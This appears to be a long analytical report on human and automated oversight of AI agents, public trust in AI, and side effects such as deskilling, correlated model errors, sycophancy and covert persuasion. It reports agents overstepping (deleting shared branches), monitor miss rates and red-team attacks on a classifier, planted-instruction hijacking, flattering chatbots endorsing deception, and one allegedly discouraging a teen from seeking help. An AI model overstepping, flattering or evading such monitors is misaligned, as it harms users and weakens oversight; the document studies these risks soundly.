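Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training,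 authority and support.

These articles cover competence and authority well. They contain little about time, unless "support" includes it, and nothing about whether errors will be frequent enough to keep overseers attentive. They set no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch. Awareness is also a weak safeguard if clinicians follow a system they know is unreliable.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation helps most when each person is good at catching errors. Two reviewers who each independently caught 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%.

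Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the broader case against such rules before the Act became law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies help governments justify adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human check makes an algorithm look safe and provides someone to blame when it fails. Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public should be able to examine both claims.

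Williams reaches much the same view of the New York courts. Their rules and guidelines call for error rates and independent tests that mostly don't exist, so the courts rely on checklists, training and review instead. He cites a Mississippi case in which a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material.

The experiments above support the first fault Green identifies for the kinds of review they tested, but they don't show that every kind of review fails. The second fault remains even if some reviewers do well, because a regulator who accepts "a person checks it" without asking how many errors that person catches can't tell good oversight from bad. If an agency had to publish the share of errors its reviewers catch, it would find it much harder to use them to avoid responsibility for the system's mistakes.

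### Fewer, larger decisions

Defenders of human review can reply that people fail when they have to approve hundreds of small steps, and would do better with a few important decisions. The gap between 39% and 3% is their best evidence. Reserving human review for important decisions also fits how people already divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

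Irreversible actions are the other obvious candidate for human review. In a February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who reviewed only those would see 8 actions in every 1,000 and could spend several minutes on each. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that governments should not require human approval of every action. That policy would suit its business, but it is also what its evidence suggests. Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of every action, so a company could comply by having its overseers concentrate on selected actions.

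This reply is incomplete, though, because users may reject a plan when they want something different, which doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. In the data-science task described by Ma and colleagues, the ruinous mistake was in the choice of approach, and most participants who submitted a model had let it through. An experiment that hid flaws in plans, as Anthropic hid dangerous commands in prompts, would largely settle whether users can spot them.

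A sound plan can also go wrong in execution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent began deleting copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. A person who approved that plan would not have been approving the deletion of the shared copies. Something still has to monitor the individual steps and pick out the few a person should see.

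### When AI checks AI

Software can check every step without getting bored, which is its main advantage over the testers. A developer can also measure it on thousands of cases before anyone depends on it. For a version of the automated check that ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model, Anthropic used 10,000 real actions by its own staff and 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
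|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then closer reasoning about whatever it flags | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic uses both stages. It accepts more than twice as many misses to block about 40 harmless actions in 10,000 instead of 850. That is reasonable for ordinary programming, but a hospital might prefer fewer misses, even if more harmless actions are blocked. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

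In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Planted commands that are clearly dangerous don't test judgments about consent well, so the 89% from the experiment may overstate how well the check works. Anthropic writes that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

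In law, automated checking is less advanced. Liu and colleagues built an agent on GPT-5 to find errors they had planted in legal briefs. It found 84.4% of them, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Judging by its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer can tolerate that, because dismissing a false alarm about whether a case exists takes a minute, but a judge's clerk with hundreds of briefs might start to ignore the warnings.

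An AI reviewer needs independent information as much as a human one does. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse at detecting overstepping. But without them, it can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a file or made it up.

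It is harder to make the reviewer's weaknesses independent of the agent's. Models from one developer have similar training and may share blind spots. A flaw in the classifier would affect every user, whereas one tired programmer endangers only his own project, and an attacker who finds the flaw can use it repeatedly. When Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions succeeded with the check switched on. This is mostly evidence about the models, because attempts against the latest ones succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the check.

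People still have to measure the checker's misses and decide how many are acceptable, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes more sense if the person sees only a few consequential changes and has a reason to look closely at each, even though Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Claude Code already does something similar. After the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user knows that something may be wrong, which the testers in the experiment did not.

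## What do governments and companies expect from greater trust in AI, and does it follow?

Governments and companies usually want people to trust AI more. They expect greater trust to increase use, and greater use to bring better services and economic growth. One aim of the EU AI Act, set out in its first article, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". A 2019 Belgian strategy stated that without public trust, "innovation is off the table". Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, quote that line and many like it from other countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, call public trust "central to sustained acceptance and adoption" of AI. The consulting firm KPMG helped pay for their survey, which a team at the University of Melbourne ran independently.

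The argument is that trust increases use and use brings benefits, but either step can fail. People may use AI without trusting it, or trust it but have no use for it. Even heavy use may bring little benefit if the system is poor or people handle its output badly.

### Use has risen while trust has fallen

Gillespie and colleagues questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Two-thirds said they regularly chose to use AI, and 54% were wary of trusting it, so at least one person in five did both. The team had asked some of the same questions in 17 of those countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT:

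| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| People willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| People who see AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| People worried about AI | 49% | 62% |

Later American polls show the same pattern. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who use AI daily in their private lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never do fell from 51% to 38%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by March 2026 use had grown further, but more people saw harm in AI and trust was still low. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in September thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In an Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% said that products using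 AI made them nervous.

Not all of these questions measure trust. Someone can rely on a chatbot for recipes, with good reason, and still think the companies behind it are moving too fast.

Use can grow without trust for several reasons. Gillespie and colleagues found that people have more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society, and someone with a report to finish cares about technical ability. Much everyday use also puts little at risk. A person who asks a chatbot to shorten an email will probably read the result before sending it, so she hardly needs to trust the chatbot. Others feel they have no choice, and half of the employees surveyed thought they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

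People who trust AI tend to use it more, but this doesn't mean that trust has to rise for use to rise. Suppose half of a country's workers trust AI. Of these, 65% use it, compared with 43% of the rest, so 54% of all workers use it. Two years later only 40% trust it, but the tools are better and often free, so use has risen to 80% among those who trust AI and 58% among those who don't. Overall use has risen to 67% even though trust has fallen, and workers who trust AI are still more likely to use it.

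Polls do not show whether people use AI because they trust it or trust it because they use it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 46% of non-users gave negative answers about AI and 11% gave positive ones. Heavy users were also more negative than positive, but by a smaller margin, 34% to 23%. They may have started out more favourable, or good experiences may have won some of them over.

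Trust probably matters most when people have a free choice and much at stake. Labow reports that only 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the midterm elections, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. These low figures are consistent with that, though many voters don't look anything up at all.

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust. Confidence in institutions and safeguards had by far the most weight (0.62), followed by expected benefits (0.23) and knowledge of AI (0.11), while worry about risks had little (−0.08). Governments could take this as a reason to concentrate on regulation, but some of the 0.62 may come from asking people much the same thing twice. A person who is confident that companies and governments will use AI in the public interest has nearly said that she trusts AI. The model also predicts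 whether people approve of AI rather than whether they use it.

### Why countries differ

In countries with emerging economies, such as India, Nigeria and Brazil, 57% of people trust AI and 80% use it regularly. In advanced economies, 39% trust it and 58% use it regularly. Similar shares of the two groups worry about AI's risks (78% and 79%), but 82% of people in emerging economies say they have experienced or seen its benefits, compared with 65% in advanced ones.

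Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI does more good where it fills a gap, such as a shortage of doctors. If so, people in different countries may reasonably view the same system differently. A symptom checker that would be a poor substitute for a Dutch family doctor could be well worth using in a village days from the nearest clinic. Similarly, the translator's AI had to be right 94% of the time to replace her on brochure pages, but only 40% of the time if nobody would otherwise translate them.

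Confidence in institutions matters too. In emerging economies, 84% of people have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 64% in advanced economies. Some of this gap may come from surveying people online. In a poorer country, an online survey misses people without internet access, who are likely to be poorer, and people on low incomes in this study trusted AI less. The gap remained when the team adjusted for age and education, but that may not fully correct for the people the survey missed.

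### Does knowing more about AI make people more willing to use it?

Gillespie and colleagues found that people with some training in AI were almost twice as likely to trust it as those without. Many governments would conclude that teaching people about AI will encourage them to use it. But in 2025 the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. These people were more likely to find AI magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need a human mind, though they didn't think it more capable or ethical than better-informed people did.

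The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies measured knowledge differently. Tully and colleagues mainly tested what people knew, while Gillespie and colleagues relied largely on how well people felt they understood and could use AI, and on whether they had had any training. People can misjudge how much they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which covers a survey of 5,154 adults in summer 2026, quotes researcher Katherine Ognyanova as saying that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. People who take AI courses may also have liked AI to begin with.

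Knowing more about AI doesn't always make people more cautious either. Kieslich and colleagues, who surveyed Germans about legal AI, cite research in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks. A government therefore can't count on courses to raise or lower trust. It would do better to judge those courses by whether people then use AI for tasks it does well and check its work on tasks it does badly.

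### A strong case: breast screening in Sweden

The second link, from use to benefit, has unusually good evidence in breast screening. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist.

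*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers each method found and how much work it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gave the final results, adding the *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and which were found before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

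| | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The increase in cancers found is very unlikely to be due to chance.

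The result for interval cancers is weaker than the publicity suggested. Lund University announced a 12% reduction, which a radiologist writing for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called a clinically relevant improvement. But a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's designers had decided in advance that AI would pass if the results ruled out a 20% increase, so it narrowly passed. Gommers and colleagues have good evidence that AI reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

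Screening found 76 extra cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by far more, so most of the extra tumours would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, but others might never have caused trouble, and treating those would have done the women only harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial measured neither deaths nor such overdiagnosis. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the extra cancers were invasive, and that about half of the additional non-invasive ones were of the most aggressive grade.

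Other countries have also seen gains of varying size. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, and that a study of 463,094 women in Germany found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. In another Swedish trial, one radiologist working with AI found only about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across three prospective studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the improvement depends on the AI tool and on how a clinic fits it into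 its work.

The public's trust had little to do with the benefit of AI in Swedish breast screening. The women noticed no difference, because AI was used only after their examination. Radiologists still looked at every mammogram. A health service can decide whether to adopt the method by reading the results. Trust mattered most among a fairly small number of doctors and officials, who could examine the evidence themselves.

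### Uneven gains elsewhere

Giving people a good system doesn't guarantee that they will benefit from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have distrusted its correct answers or not known how to question it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would not by itself have solved either problem.

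In ordinary workplaces, a few people get most of the benefit. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among those with jobs, 55% didn't use AI regularly for work, while a third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% reported saving eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, similarly reports that AI users are more likely to already have good jobs.

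More trust might persuade some of the 55% to start using AI, but many of them may have jobs, such as roofing, in which today's AI has little to offer however much they trust it.

These figures also come from the workers' own estimates, and saved time adds to economic growth only if someone uses it productively. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort or in how much they worked with others. Some of the saved time goes to fixing mistakes, and over half of the employees in the 47-country survey said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

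### What distrust costs

Too little trust can also do harm. The best-known evidence concerns *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than a person. In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, often their own. The forecasts were of outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

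It is sensible to lose some confidence in a forecaster after seeing it err. The mistake was losing more confidence in the model than in the human, who erred more. The same researchers later found that letting people adjust an imperfect model's forecasts, even if only slightly, made them much more willing to use it.

Algorithm aversion is far from universal. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Most participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may partly explain why the results differed from Dietvorst's. Many people now follow chatbots too readily, as the experiments on film details and reasoning puzzles showed,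 so a government can't assume that aversion is its citizens' main problem.

In some cases, we can estimate what is lost by distrusting AI. At the rates in the MASAI trial, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 more cancers and need about 92,000 fewer readings each year if it switched from the standard method to screening with AI. Each year of delay loses those gains, though we don't yet know how many lives they would save. Similarly, a city that keeps out driverless taxis with Waymo's safety record loses the chance to prevent injuries.

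This estimate should include only delay caused by unjustified distrust. Before January 2026, a cautious health service had a good reason to wait, because nobody yet knew whether the new method would lead to more interval cancers. It may still want to know whether the program works on its own machines and patients and is worth the money, since MASAI tested one AI system in one country and did not assess value for money. Buying software and training staff also take time, even when people trust the product.

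### Raise trust, or deserve it?

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks "more trust" is the wrong aim, because people should trust those who are trustworthy and not the rest. In her view, an institution can't produce trust on its own, since others have to give it, so it should concentrate on being trustworthy and on giving people evidence they can use to judge it. Her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC also questioned polls that seemed to show a collapse of public trust, because people still relied on professions and services they said they distrusted. The figures on AI also show people relying on it while saying they distrust it.

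Krüger and Wilson are harsher. After reading over 100 publications on AI and society, including 29 government strategies and white papers, they concluded that many treated the public's trust as a commodity. Some writers wanted people to trust AI because it was coming anyway. Others described trust as a resource, as when the Nordic Council of Ministers called it "a type of gold" for its members. Others valued it as a way to open markets or, in Krüger and Wilson's account, to collect data from willing users. The two argue that this approach ignores whether the systems deserve trust and treats the interests of users and sellers as the same.

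Krüger and Wilson say they chose the publications selectively. Most of the quotations predate ChatGPT, and a minister who hopes that people will trust AI may also be working to make it safe. Their complaint still identifies a real gap in the adoption argument, which would apply equally to a bad product and a good one. They are less convincing when they object to the words "overtrust" and "undertrust" for implying that trust can be measured out like the ingredients of a cake. To call someone's trust excessive is to compare it with what the system deserves, which is the comparison Krüger and Wilson want people to make.

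There is still a case for building public confidence. Trust doesn't reliably follow performance, as Dietvorst's experiments showed, and few people will read a trial report. If a government only improves AI systems, people may leave good ones unused for years. Where that happens, it makes sense to publicise the evidence, answer common fears, and let people try a system in situations where mistakes do little harm.

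The value of such a campaign depends on whether it lets people tell good systems from bad ones. Suppose suppliers offer one AI program to each of 100 hospitals. Seventy of the programs would each bring $1 million in benefits, and 30 would each do $3 million in harm. A campaign that persuaded every hospital to buy would cause a net loss of $20 million. If published test results let each hospital recognise a bad program, the gain could be as much as $70 million, even though fewer hospitals would use AI.

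The measures that reassure people most are not always the ones that make a system safer. Gillespie and colleagues asked people what would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Letting a human correct or override it appealed to 84%, and assurance by an independent third party to 74%, the lowest figure for any measure on the list. A government that wanted only to raise confidence would therefore put a person in charge of each system and worry less about outside testing. But it took a test to find that people in that position let through 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

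## What side effects does trust in AI have?

Trust in AI can have unintended effects. A doctor who relies on an X-ray program for years may become worse at reading scans without it, even if the program is excellent. If every hospital in the country buys the same program, they will all miss the same tumours. Some side effects come from trusting a system more than it deserves, so better AI or better-judged trust would prevent them. Others arise even when the AI is right, and these may grow as AI improves because people will have more reason to rely on it.

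### Losing skills, and never learning them

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) predicted that automation would erode the skills of people in industrial control rooms. Automation leaves an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Physical skills fade without practice, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when she has to take over. She will also need more skill than usual then, because something has probably gone wrong with the process. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which their successors could not be expected to have.

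Her remedies were a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The most successful systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training", since their operators get the least practice. At one plant she knew of, the operators had found their own remedy, switching the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

Bainbridge argued from earlier research on operators and did not measure any loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tried to measure it among Polish doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days and not others. The researchers studied 19 doctors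 who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

A European medical society warned of this risk in 2019, but Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most. They suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less focused without them.

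Changes in the patients or the workload could also explain some of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites critics who point out that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and that nobody recorded how long they spent looking. A simple loss of skill also doesn't easily explain why, on days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. Either the AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or chance played a part.

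A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. They counted how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
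|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The Polish study estimated that exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31%. The Norwegian data are consistent with a lasting cut of at most about 24% for the experienced doctors and 21% for the others.

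Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case losing it would have made little difference. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reasonably calls the evidence inconsistent.

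Even a real loss of skill matters only when doctors have to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI added that much to the lowered Polish rate, doctors would find adenomas in 22.4% of patients without AI and 30.5% with it. Overall detection would then be at least as high as before AI if doctors used it in at least 74% of examinations. If doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, as the Polish centres recorded, detection would stay below its earlier level even if they used AI in every examination.

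People who are still learning seem to be at greater risk than experts, and the evidence about them comes from randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a software library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. The time saved with AI was too small to distinguish from chance, although Shen and Tamkin had expected it to make people faster.

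How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
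| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People chose their own approach, so curiosity rather than the approach may explain why some programmers learned more. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody needed the library for their job.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in larger groups. People practised fractions for about ten minutes, some with an AI that would give them the answers, and then tried three problems alone. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these problems and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed 26% of the unaided group and only 3% of the AI group, who could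 get the answers from the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people, excluded people based on a test taken before the practice instead, and the gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. The AI group also gave up on more problems, but in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance. Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

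Making AI easier to use may leave people less able to work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people asked for more help when it was easier to get, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. However, weaker players may have asked more often, which could also explain the worse results.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such trials do not establish a durable loss of skill. They mainly show that people learn less from a task when something else does it for them, as they would if a friend did it. A fairly simple remedy may be to design the help to support learning. In a trial with high-school students that the same paper cites, unrestricted AI help with mathematics lowered later unaided scores, but a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this.

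### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. On average there will be 1,000 wrongful rejections, however they are distributed among the applicants. If the ten programs err independently, about 650 people suffer at least one wrongful rejection, but each person's chance of being rejected everywhere is only one in 10 billion. If all ten employers use the same program, about 900 people are never wrongly rejected and about 100 are rejected by every employer. No employer would notice the difference, because each sees the same error rate either way.

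Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described this risk in 2021 and compared it to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Buying from different suppliers protects against it less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

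Some of this agreement may be harmless. Accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible. The official answer to a test question is also sometimes wrong, and good models will then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Neither point explains the whole gap, and a shared mistake does the same damage whatever its cause.

A simple formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group of N models is worth, if ρ is the correlation between their errors:

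independent opinions = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

However many agents there are, together they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between forecasts by agents running on the same model was about 0.68, so ten agents were worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint forecasts were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent's 70.2%. Using different models helps somewhat. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models traded in the same market situations. After excluding each model's response to a wrong price, it found the remaining behaviour so correlated that no number of models would be worth more than about two independent traders.

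Acting alike helps when the shared information is right. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed a share's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when all the AI traders received the same false commentary that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than it seemed, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. The commentary told the AI traders to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they followed instructions. Real markets also contain people and programs that would profit from correcting the error.

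In hiring, even accurate judgements can shut people out if every employer makes the same ones. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked real CVs with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable for the job.

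Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate shared good judgement from shared prejudice. They tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The models chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. Post-training made them better at matching candidates' skills to the job, so they agreed more, and the share of candidates they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made most of them less likely to choose older candidates. As a result, the share consistently rejected ranged from 12.2% in one demographic group to 21.7% in another. More accurate hiring would justify some of the extra rejections but not this difference. The models were all small enough to run on a single chip, so leading models may behave differently.

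However, software that affects who gets interviews doesn't change the number of vacancies. If every firm wants the same few people, most firms must move down their lists. When Kim and colleagues simulated this, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model, because the applicants ranked highest had more offers to choose from. The firms hired the best people when each used a recent model, even though recent models make more similar mistakes, so accuracy mattered more than variety. This defence of using similar models works for employers with posts to fill, but it is weaker for loans or insurance, because a lender or insurer that turns down one person doesn't have to accept someone else.

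Insurers face a similar problem when they buy software from several firms that all build on one model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a model that misjudges a type of building across many insurers' portfolios. Adding suppliers that use the same model doesn't reduce this risk, although insurers with different customers and calculations may still make different decisions. Institutions share models largely because doing so spreads the cost of development.

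### Flattery, persuasion and attachment

A chatbot can win trust by agreeing with people. Users tend to prefer answers that support them, and developers train models partly on what users prefer. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their two experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a real quarrel of their own. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more, in a study that measured moral and performance trust separately, and were keener to use it again.

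Misplaced trust in a flattering AI reinforces itself, because the flattery is a fault that also makes people like the system. Researchers had warned about this tendency for years before the experiments. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, so nobody knows how many friendships flattery has ended. Developers can reduce it quickly when they want to, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too flattering. They have less reason to remove a milder form that keeps customers coming back.

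Many people have also feared that a trusted chatbot could change its users' opinions without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

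Persuasion by AI is a serious possibility, but in this test it did not depend on concealment. An open debate gives the chatbot a whole conversation to make its case, while the covert version had to wait for a chance to make it. The experiment covered only one policy, and people may be easier to sway on subjects they know less about. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users in the same direction.

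People can become attached to a chatbot even if it gives no bad advice. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled by how quickly people confided in it. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites polling in which 37% of British adults had used a chatbot for mental health support. It also describes people who felt bereaved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. In one court case, the parents of a 16-year-old American who took his own life allege that ChatGPT became his main confidant and discouraged him from letting his family see that he needed help.

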